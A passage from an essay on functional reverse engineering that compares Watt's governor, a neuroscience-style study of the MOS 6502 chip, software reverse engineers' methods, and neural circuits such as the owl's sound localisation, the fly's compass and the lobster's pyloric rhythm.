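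The arithmetic reproduces Brown and Young's observations that repeated features grow stronger and hold back new ones, and that old values persist. The full model also lets some features learn faster than others and affect one another, which allows for feature confusion. It has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 networks in the study, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to networks with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of networks with two. A version that left out everything before the last stage did worse. One that included both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter only a little overall.

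This success is limited to one type of network, one training algorithm and a single training run for each network. The researchers are still most uncertain about whether the approach works for language models. The approach also starts from a description of what the trained networks prefer, so it explains how those preferences arose but does not replace the description.

### Watt's governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder raised a different objection, about systems while they are running. Using a steam engine as his main example, he argued that cognitive scientists had been too quick to assume that a thinking system must compute.

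A cotton mill needs its engine to turn at a steady speed, although the steam pressure and the load keep changing. A controller could repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve, and then move the valve. Such a device computes in the ordinary sense, using symbols for quantities like speed and pressure.

James Watt's centrifugal governor does the job without any of this. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with the equation

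d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, and the left side is the arm's angular acceleration. The terms on the right are the three influences on it:

- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward effect of the rotation, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle;
- (g/l) sin θ is the effect of gravity pulling the arm down, where g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arm;
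- r dθ/dt is friction at the hinge, which opposes the arm's movement in either direction, with r setting its strength.

Once a raised arm has settled, the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = g ÷ (l(nω)²). An arm half a metre long settles at about 60° if the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 66° if it turns 66 times.

Van Gelder denied that the governor computes, because it has no separate steps of measuring, calculating and adjusting. He also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only when both have settled. If the spindle suddenly goes from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms are still at 60° and need time to move. As they move, they change the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thought the idea of representation was too crude to describe this continuous mutual influence, which he called *coupling*. He suggested that minds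 might be coupled to bodies and surroundings in a similar way.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve depends on it to respond to the speed. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a long-time admirer of van Gelder's argument, grants that Bechtel may be partly right.

A functional reverse engineer doesn't have to settle that dispute. The governor adjusts the steam supply to keep the engine near a chosen speed because the mill's machinery needs a steady speed. We can specify this function without referring to symbols or steps. If the linkage moves the valve too far for each degree of swing, the engine can overshoot, overcorrect and keep speeding up and slowing down. The equation covers both this motion and smooth running, so we need the governor's purpose to explain why the first is a fault.

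The governor doesn't pose a problem for mechanists either. Unlike the equation for finger movements, van Gelder's equation meets Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, because its terms stand for the arms, the hinge, the gearing and what acts on them. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* also treats the governor as a causal system with feedback, using methods that Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon developed.

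But the dynamics do show something that a careless specification would get wrong. Suppose the mill connects more looms, and the engine needs a wider valve opening. The valve stays wider only if the arms stay lower, and the arms stay lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. If the new load needs the valve position that goes with an arm angle of 52°, the spindle in the example will settle at about 54 turns a minute and stay there. A step-by-step controller that kept adjusting until the measured speed was right would bring it back to 60. The specification "it keeps the speed constant" is therefore only approximately true of Watt's governor.

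There is also a risk of specifying a system's function too freely. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri et al., 2020) describes the governor in terms of *active inference*, a theory on which brains predict their sensations and act to make the predictions come true. The mathematics can be useful for modelling, but it does not show that the governor predicts anything. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues more generally that computational descriptions depend on an observer's choice of states and boundaries, and that the mapping requirement only narrows the choice. Its main subject is consciousness, which a specification does not claim to explain. Attributing a purpose to the governor seems safer than attributing predictions to it, because anyone can change the load and see whether the speed recovers.

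### Rivals or additions

Most of these critics want further explanations and could also accept a good specification. Gould later said that the spandrels paper attacked the idea that natural selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself, which "obviously happens". Lillicrap and Kording keep the objective but look for the explanation in learning. Van Gelder's argument counts against specifications that assume computation, but not against saying what a system is for. *Perverse Engineering* is the clearest rejection, and it rejects inferring a trait's evolutionary history from its design.

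The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the belief that selection explains most traits from *methodological adaptationism*, the view that looking for good design first is the most efficient way to find a trait's true cause. Methodological adaptationism could be right even if adaptations were rare, and it is close to Marr's reason for starting with the task. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick doubts that the two views are as independent as philosophers usually assume.

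The advice to look for a purpose first is safe only if researchers can find out when there isn't one. Biologists can rarely rerun evolution, but people who study small networks can repeat the training with a different first stage. If a puzzling preference disappears, they know it came from the network's history and not from its final task.

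## What reverse engineering of machines and software shows

Engineers can explain a radio or a computer chip at every level, so researchers can study one with the methods they would use on a living thing and then check their findings against the known design. They have no such reference for checking an account of how a brain works.

### A radio and a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined how his fellow biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. They would collect many working radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stopped the music. One laboratory would find that the radio needs its long metal aerial. Another would find radios that play without the aerial but need a certain piece of graphite. The two would argue about which component matters more until somebody noticed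 the switch that selects between them.

Eventually the biologists would have a catalogue of every part, its connections and the effect of removing it. They could then replace a burnt-out component. But they would probably fail if several adjustable components were out of tune, because they couldn't tell a component's setting from its appearance or connections.

Lazebnik blamed the lack of a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that already had a complete circuit diagram. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical chip. The Visual6502 project had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors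 (electrically controlled switches) connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them.

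Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. One instruction might be to add the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any standard method would lead towards this description.

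They began by testing the effects of damage, forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, although the usual reasoning about brain damage would class some of the 186 as "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, and the games presumably differ in which circuits they use before the first frame.

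Neuroscientists also look for cells that fire most in response to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" whenever a transistor switched on, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They guess that the tuning reflects different stages of the game, with certain colours happening to appear while the chip is performing certain operations.

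The wiring diagram was more informative. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the chip's registers into types by how they were connected. One type contained the transistors that store digital states, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn "on" signals into "off" and vice versa. Another type controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and nobody could work out from the groups how the chip carries out an instruction.

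Finally, Jonas and Kording used *dimensionality reduction*, which summarises the activity of thousands of parts with a few signals. They chose six because that gave the most interpretable results. Some followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that determines whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. These results are true, and a neuroscientist could publish the equivalent for a brain, but they reveal very little about how the chip processes information, since any processor of this kind needs a clock and has to read and write.

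*Granger causality*, a method for detecting influence between regions, did worse. It tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly showed the registers affecting the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

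So these methods did not produce an understanding of the chip, even with a complete record of its parts and their activity. The wiring diagram was enough to build a simulator that runs *Donkey Kong*, but someone could have built it without knowing what an adder is.

### Was it a fair test?

One objection is that games are a poor choice of behaviour to study. A game is a program stored in memory outside the processor, which executes whatever instructions it receives. Asking which transistors are for *Donkey Kong* is like asking which piano keys are for a particular sonata. Jonas and Kording accept much of this, and say that damaging transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetical operation. They used games anyway because neuroscientists can't make a brain do only one thing at a time.

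The test they used, whether a first frame appears, also throws away a lot of information. The binary register with the broken carry still gives 7 for 3 + 4 but gives 6 for 3 + 5. Anyone who could feed it sums would soon notice that the total is 2 too small whenever both numbers are odd and correct otherwise, which points to a missing carry. If the same fault occurred inside a game, the researcher would learn only whether the game started. However, a researcher would have to suspect that the circuit adds before thinking to feed it sums.

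A more serious objection is that neuroscientists normally bring hypotheses to their data. Jonas and Kording admit that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. They doubt that this would help enough with the brain, because the number of possible models is enormous and people can guess the right one only if the brain is fairly simple. But their experiment gives no evidence about how well hypothesis-driven research works, since they didn't do any. Their conclusion is also more modest than their title. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but wouldn't with the approaches they currently use.

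Most of the differences between a brain and a microprocessor make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of part, it behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can interfere with anything in it. But Jonas and Kording concede that a mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip, which uses the same few circuits for almost everything. Damage to one area may therefore reveal more in a brain than in a processor.

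The experiment is most useful as a check on methods. If a method would have led researchers to report a transistor specialised for *Donkey Kong*, they need some other reason to believe a neuron is specialised when the same method suggests it.

### Assigning concepts to code

A microprocessor without its manual is hard to understand partly because nothing on it is labelled. Software shows how much the labels matter. Here is a line of code that Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, use as an example:

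`if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat, customer)`

Most people can guess that it reserves an airline seat. Now replace every name with a letter:

`if (a = f(b)) && g(a) then h(a, c)`

The structure is exactly the same, and a computer would do the same thing with it. But the line could equally come from a library system that finds a copy of a book, checks that it is on the shelf and reserves it for a reader, or from a tank's fire-control program that picks a target, checks that it is in range and assigns it to a gun.

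Biggerstaff and colleagues call the task of matching human ideas like "reserve a seat" to pieces of a program the *concept assignment problem*. They contrast such ideas with concepts like sorting or numerical integration, which a tool can recognise from the pattern of operations alone. No set of rules can identify "reserve a seat" with certainty from operations on numbers. A reader has to guess from names, comments, the grouping of the code and some knowledge of airlines until the evidence seems strong enough. In Marr's terms, a program's structure may show what it computes but not why.

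They also work through a longer example, in which someone tries to understand an unfamiliar window system that includes a debugger. Programmers use a debugger to pause a program at a chosen place, called a *breakpoint*. The debugger saves the instruction there and overwrites it with one that interrupts the program. When the program is interrupted, the debugger takes over and restores the original instruction.

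A reader who knows this will expect the code to contain a table of saved instructions, a list of their locations, functions that set and restore them, and a routine that responds to the interruption. In the example, the reader finds nearly all of these by looking for suggestive names and tracing which functions call which. The routine that responds to the interruption is missing from the call diagram because the hardware starts it and no function calls it. The reader finds it by searching outside the diagram for functions that use the same data.

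The reader knew that a part was missing from the diagram of calls because a debugger can't work without it. Someone who had only the diagram would have had no reason to think it incomplete. This is the strongest evidence in these studies for starting from a specification, although it depends on debuggers being familiar programs that mostly work the same way.

### Reverse engineers at work

Security specialists who study malicious software or look for weaknesses in other people's programs usually have only the machine code, so they often have to work without the original names of functions and variables. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 of these specialists to repeat a recent piece of work on a shared screen and explain each decision. All had at least three years' experience, and none had known in advance how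 the program was organised.

The reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues studied got an overview of a program before reading any of it closely. Fifteen of them first listed the pieces of text in the program and the system functions it called, and seven ran it to see what it did. They used this overview to choose which parts to examine, then scanned those parts for *beacons*, patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. One analyst noticed that some malware tried to contact Microsoft, Google and Bing in turn and returned a value if it got through, and concluded that it was checking for an internet connection. Another was reading a short function line by line when he saw that it filled in the numbers from 0 to 51, and that a variable called "hold" went from 0 to 4. He recognised a deck of cards and a poker hand, and stopped reading. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read line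 by line for more than 50 lines.

The engineers then tested their guesses, 13 of them by running the program under conditions they had chosen. One suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded a public version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's version had been modified.

One file is a strong test in this case. Changing almost any step of a good encryption method changes the whole output, so a modified version of Blowfish would be very unlikely to produce the same output by chance. But the test would not catch malware that used Blowfish except on one rare input.

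This resembles how a cognitive scientist might do functional reverse engineering, by guessing at a purpose early and then running an experiment. But the study can't show how often the guesses are wrong, because the participants were repeating work they had already finished. Other research gives some reason for concern about wrong guesses. According to *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), a survey of research on how people understand machine code, programmers look for beacons (recognizable features of the code) that *confirm* their hypotheses. In *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), experienced engineers had difficulty keeping track of their hypotheses.

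In *Un-Building Blocks*, a dissertation on reverse engineering physical devices, Garcia (2015) has the engineer identify a device's functions before opening it. Garcia's list of ways to fail includes missing a function, making one up, and breaking things before understanding them. Garcia also has a category for features with no function, such as decoration, by-products of manufacturing and "designer mischief". So an engineer can't assume that every feature has a purpose, even in a device known to be designed.

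Still, knowing that a person made something helps a great deal in reverse engineering it. One of Votipka's participants used a decompiler, a tool that translates machine code into a more readable form but sometimes makes mistakes. When its output seemed to contain an infinite loop, he blamed the tool, on the well-founded assumption that "in programming, no one does anything all that odd".

### Porcelain and the System/360

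These engineers wanted to understand a program, while others want to copy a product. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue that cognitive scientists who talk about reverse engineering mix up two incompatible forms of it.

Potters in Jingdezhen, China, made porcelain for centuries before anyone in Europe could. European governments sent spies, and entrepreneurs tried making it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Makers in Florence produced a soft imitation in about 1575. Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, produced true hard porcelain in 1708, and Josiah Spode introduced bone china, which contains the ash of cattle bones, in 1794. One tests such a copy by comparing properties such as whiteness and how much light it lets through with those of real porcelain. Each match is further evidence of success, and a near miss suggests what to change.

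The other case is the System/360, a series of computers that IBM began selling in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build machines that could run the software written for it, and the first of their Unified System computers appeared in 1971. The engineers had studied IBM's machines closely, with the help of licences and industrial espionage, but their own machines only had to run IBM's programs and could differ inside. According to a CIA report that Guest and colleagues quote, one model, the ES-1040, had instruction logic that did not seem to come from any Western machine. When an IBM program didn't run, the failure gave the engineers little idea of what to fix.

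Guest and colleagues state the two tasks formally. Someone copying a substance T looks for a set of ingredients and a method that together yield a substance S, where

for every relevant property *t* of T, S has a property *s* with *s* ≈ *t*.

Someone copying a computer *t* looks for a design and a set of electronic parts that together make a computer *c*, where

*c*(P, *i*) = *t*(P, *i*) for every program P that runs on *t* and every input *i*.

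The second condition places no requirements on what is inside either computer. In general, no procedure can check it, because there are endlessly many programs and inputs, so engineers also rely on their knowledge of how computers work.

| | Porcelain | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Material properties | What programs do |
| Possible solutions | Very few | Infinitely many |
| Value of matching internal properties | It is the test | Irrelevant |
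| Time taken | Centuries | Under a decade |

Guest and colleagues argue that some neuroscientists treat the mind as a substance while claiming to believe it is a computer. Many neuroscientists say that the brain is a computer, and some of them also score artificial networks by how well the activity inside a network predicts recordings from an animal's visual cortex. They take a high score as a sign that the network works like the brain. Comparing insides this way is suited to testing a substance such as porcelain. If the mind is a computer, a network with quite different insides might compute the same thing, and similar insides would not prove that a network does.

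The charge is at least half right, because correlation is weak evidence of a shared function. Jonas and Kording found transistors that were strongly tuned to pixel brightness but had no direct role in producing it. Even a close match between outputs can hide a different computation. If two prices are independent and uniformly distributed between £0 and £1, the cube-root register's totals have a correlation of about 0.94 with the true sums. That would be a very good match by the standards of biological data, even though the register computes the wrong function.

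It is less clear that the neuroscientists contradict themselves. Guest and colleagues point out that the screens of two identical laptops can be completely uncorrelated if one user is watching a video and the other is programming. But neuroscientists show the network and the animal the same pictures, so the fair comparison is between two laptops playing the same video.

Multiple realisation means that many mechanisms could do the same job, but a scientist may still want to know which one a particular brain uses. The Soviet engineers needed only what Fodor calls weak equivalence, because they had no reason to care how IBM's circuits worked as long as the software ran. A historian of the System/360 would care about the circuits, and so would want strong equivalence, but could not find out how they worked by opening an ES-1040.

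The Unified System's computers matched more than the output of IBM's machines. They had to accept the same machine instructions and work with the same kinds of connection to other equipment, so they shared IBM's structure down to a certain level but could differ below it. A neuroscientist can, without contradiction, hope for a network that similarly shares the brain's algorithm but not its cells. A correlation score is a poor way to establish that a network does this. A better way is to swap activity between inputs, as researchers do when they test for causal abstraction, though this is much easier in a network than in a brain.

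### Things nobody engineered

Guest and colleagues claim that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of things that nobody engineered. In both of their cases, they say, engineers needed information about how the original was made. The Soviet bloc had IBM's documents, and a Jesuit missionary wrote two letters to France describing how the potters of Jingdezhen worked. No such documents exist for a mind. Engineers can also assume that a computer has separate modules, because other engineers needed to build and test it, but nothing guarantees that a brain has them.

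The porcelain story supports this less than it seems to. The missionary wrote his first letter in 1712, four years after Böttger had succeeded, so Böttger can't have learned the method from it. Lazebnik's paper also contains a counterexample. The body produces urea and nobody engineered it, but about two hundred years ago a chemist made it from inorganic materials, which astonished people who had thought only living things could make it.

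Part of the claim is true by definition, since Guest and colleagues define reverse engineering as extracting knowledge from something human-made. They do not object to analysing a mental capacity, writing a specification and building a model of it, which they would call ordinary theorising. They mainly object to the belief that scientists can understand the mind only by rebuilding it, which functional reverse engineering does not require. Their doubts about modules do apply to one step the method requires, checking the specification against the parts.

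Trained networks are a good test of the claim because they fall between its two categories. The company that trains a network knows its architecture, training data and objective, which people chose, but nobody decides what any particular neuron will do. Anyone with the file of weights can duplicate the network, and the duplicate meets both formal conditions because all its properties match, as do its outputs on every input. But copying the file doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the network. So neither formal task describes what an interpretability researcher is trying to do, and the difficulty of copying a mind is little evidence of whether such research can succeed.

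A trained network lacks a designer's reason for each part, so a researcher who finds something odd in one can't dismiss it on the grounds that programmers don't write code like that. Component names don't help either, because a label like "layer 10, head 7" gives only a position. Language models offer a partial substitute because their inputs and outputs are words, so a researcher can see which words activate a component and which words it makes more likely.

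That has been enough for some successes, such as McDougall and colleagues' account of the copy-suppressing head and the quotation-mark circuit that Gao's team found, though in a model it had trained to be easy to read. In 2017 Jonas and Kording could still describe all but the simpler artificial networks as completely opaque, but that is no longer true.

These results count against the claim that the method can't work on parts nobody designed. In both cases the researchers took their standard from the task, so they didn't need a designer's reasons. That approach may not work for the part of the head's effect that copy suppression leaves unexplained. This part could be useful in a way nobody has thought of, or it could be a by-product of training, and there is no designer who could say which.

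## What neuroscience shows

Nobody designed the brain either, but neuroscientists have explained a few of its circuits well enough to tell whether they first discovered what each circuit does (its specification) or how it does it (its mechanism).

### The owl and the gerbil

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening. Sound from the right reaches its right ear slightly before its left, and for a distant source the difference is roughly

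time difference = distance between the ears × sin θ ÷ speed of sound,

where θ is the angle from straight ahead. Suppose the ears are 5 cm apart and the mouse is 30° to the right. The sound travels an extra 2.5 cm to the left ear, which at 343 metres per second takes about 73 microseconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, more than ten times as long, so it is not obvious how neurons could measure the difference.

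Long before anyone found the neurons involved, psychologists knew that listeners locate sounds using the time difference between the ears. He et al. trace this finding to behavioural work in the 1930s. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism in which each cell in a row fires most when impulses from the two ears arrive together. Fibres from the left ear run along the row from one end and fibres from the right ear run from the other, so each cell receives the two signals with a different pair of delays. For a mouse 30° to the right, the impulses coincide at the cell whose right-ear signal travels for 73 microseconds longer than its left-ear signal. This requires about 0.3 mm of extra fibre if impulses travel at 4 metres per second. The position of the most active cell then indicates the direction of the sound.

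In the 1980s Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found almost exactly this arrangement in the owl's brainstem. In this case the specification came first, so anatomists knew what to look for.

Jeffress was thinking about human hearing, and many physiologists expected mammals to work the same way. But recordings from guinea pigs and gerbils around 2000 suggested otherwise. Many of the cells responded best to time differences too large for the animal's small head to produce, so they could not form a row with one cell for each direction. Their activity rises as a sound moves towards the opposite side, and the brain could work out the direction by comparing activity in its two halves. In gerbils, blocking inhibition changed which time difference a cell preferred, which the length of its fibres alone would not explain. Researchers still disagree about the details and about how far larger mammals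 resemble gerbils.

Physiologists knew what had to be computed and had confirmed one mechanism for it, but they could not infer from this how another species does it. A fuller specification of the problem may explain why species differ. Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best arrangement of cells depends on head size and the pitch of the sounds. Two broad groups of cells work best for a small head and low sounds, while a full row of cells suits the higher sounds that owls use.

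### The fly's compass

An animal turning in the dark can keep track of its heading by adding up its turns. If it turns at 90° per second for half a second, its estimate should change by 45°.

In the 1990s theorists proposed a circuit that could do this, now called a *ring attractor*. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes how it works. In a simple version, eight groups of cells form a ring, one for each 45° of heading. Each group excites its neighbours and inhibits the groups further away, so activity settles into a single bump that stays in place without input. Two more sets of cells become active when the animal turns, one for left turns and one for right. Each of these cells takes input from one position on the ring and sends output to the next, which moves the bump around the ring.

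The theorists started from the task, but they also wanted to explain cells in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular way. They were guessing how these cells were connected, and according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure those connections in mammals.

The test came in 2015, when Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump of activity in the fruit fly's brain that followed a landmark. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists the features the bump shared with ring attractors. It persisted when the landmark disappeared. When the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump locked onto one and occasionally switched to the other. A circuit that only relayed visual input would have gone quiet when the landmark disappeared and shown two bumps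 when there were two landmarks.

Researchers mapped the wiring later still. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) point out in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* that most earlier models had assumed that neurons connect if they overlap under a light microscope. They tested 70 pairs of cell types by stimulating one type and recording from the other. In 2021, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues published the region's first complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. The fly's compass does have the connections of a ring attractor, and its neurons also sit in a physical ring, which the theory did not require.

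Locusts have a circuit that corresponds to the fly's but has different connections. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both and found that each can work as a ring attractor. The fly's pattern of inhibition lets its circuit respond faster to turns, while extra connections make the locust's more tolerant of noise. Both circuits keep track of heading, so describing their function that way doesn't explain these differences. A better specification would include how fast and how reliable the heading estimate has to be, which researchers would have to work out from how each insect lives.

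### Starting from the wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map helped researchers find the neurons that make a worm back away from a touch. They destroyed candidate neurons with a laser and tested the worm again. But they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and which cells sense touch.

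The map has proved much harder to use without such knowledge. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that the worm's wiring alone does not predict well how activity spreads between neurons. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Mathematical analysis of the wiring has been somewhat better at identifying groups of neurons that work together. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that one such analysis "rediscovered" several known circuits. This is encouraging, although researchers could recognise the circuits only because earlier experiments had shown what they do.

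Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly good results by simulating the fruit fly's central brain, about 127,000 neurons, from its connectome and a prediction of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, lets the total decay over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The model has one adjustable number, the strength of a single synapse.

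A hungry fly extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, when it tastes sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections between neurons, that neuron fired in only one of 100 runs.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

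| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The top row is more impressive, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis and the model found 10 of them with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

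Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons instead inhibited the proboscis, though not enough to stop it responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of sensory neurons would not activate a cell they connect to directly. Someone who looked only at the connections would probably have predicted that they would activate it.

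The model's failures also help show what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no inhibition to remove. The model also did badly on a neuron called Usnea, which probably relies on slower chemical signals that the connectome does not show.

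But even this model relied on more than wiring. Shiu and colleagues already knew what the circuit was for. They knew which neurons detect sugar, which neuron lifts the proboscis, and that activating the sugar neurons should activate it. The connectome supplied the pathway between them.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) relied more explicitly on function to model the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, they built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly. This left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They set these numbers by assuming that the circuit's task is to detect motion and training the network to do this on video, rather than by fitting them to recordings.

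Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or dimming light. The typical response across the ten networks matched these findings for all 32. The networks also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect moving edges.

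Lappalainen and colleagues then removed each ingredient in turn. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted cells' light and dark preferences correctly, but predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly. Networks that had the task but only a rough version of the wiring also predicted neural activity poorly. The evidence that knowing the task helps therefore comes mainly from the motion results, not from the perfect score on light and dark. Decades of research on this part of the brain had already suggested the right task, and nobody knows how well the method would work with a wrong one.

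Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, comes closer to starting from the mechanism. He used the wiring of the same region to predict that six little-understood cell types help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. This is a prediction of function from structure, although the idea of an orientation detector came from research on mammals, and Seung left the prediction for others to test. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) warns more generally that a fixed wiring diagram usually allows many patterns of activity, but adds that recordings from a small number of neurons can settle which one is real.

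### One rhythm from many circuits

Muscles squeeze a filter in the lobster's stomach in a steady three-part rhythm called the *pyloric rhythm*. A small group of identified neurons produces this rhythm, and biologists have worked out how those neurons connect. Even in this small circuit, biologists can't tell from the connections alone how strong each one has to be.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

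About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the gaps between bursts, and required a circuit to fall within the lobsters' range on all of them. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

The successful circuits had very little else in common. Some produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their synapses differed several-fold in strength. The exception was one synapse between two of the neurons, which was nearly always weak, as it is in the real animal. The search could therefore identify a part whose strength matters, as well as many whose strength can vary if others compensate.

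Averaging measurements from many animals, a common practice in biology, can produce a description of a circuit that would not work. Suppose a rhythm requires the strengths of two synapses to multiply to 100. One healthy animal has strengths of 2 and 50, and another has 50 and 2. Their averages are 26 and 26, which multiply to 676, so a circuit with those strengths would not produce the rhythm.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits could show that real animals vary like the models. Simulations show what could work, but animals might use only a small part of that range. Later measurements have made such variation in animals more plausible. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important quantities vary two- to six-fold between real animals.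 Newer simulations also show wide variation among models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, from 2026, seven of the 15 adjustable parameters in a set of similar circuits covered more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

Functionalists can take this as a clear case of multiple realisation, since the rhythm stays much the same while the details vary. But the case is limited, because nearly all the circuits use the same kinds of neuron and the same possible connections. A mechanist can therefore say that they share one mechanism with different settings. The settings also affect how the circuits fail. Marder found that crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but that their rhythms break down in different ways when the change is extreme, much as the cash registers looked the same until they broke.

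Prinz and colleagues also based their standard for a correct rhythm on what lobsters do rather than on what a stomach needs. Their 15 measures specify what the rhythm should be but not why, so a circuit just outside the range might filter food perfectly well.

### The dispute over grid cells

In 2005 researchers reported neurons in rats that each fire when the animal reaches any of the points on a regular hexagonal lattice across a room. These *grid cells* come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and each module has its own spacing.

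Most researchers think that grid cells help with *path integration*, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. A corridor with 15 positions, numbered from 0 to 14, shows why the arrangement would suit this task. Suppose one module has three cells that take turns along the corridor, and another has five, with the cells in each module also numbered from 0. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module and cell 2 of the second are active, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and 5. One step to the right moves each module on by one, to cells 2 and 3, and only position 8 has that combination. Eight cells can therefore distinguish 15 positions, and the same rule for taking a step works everywhere. If each cell fired at irregular places, the brain would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each position.

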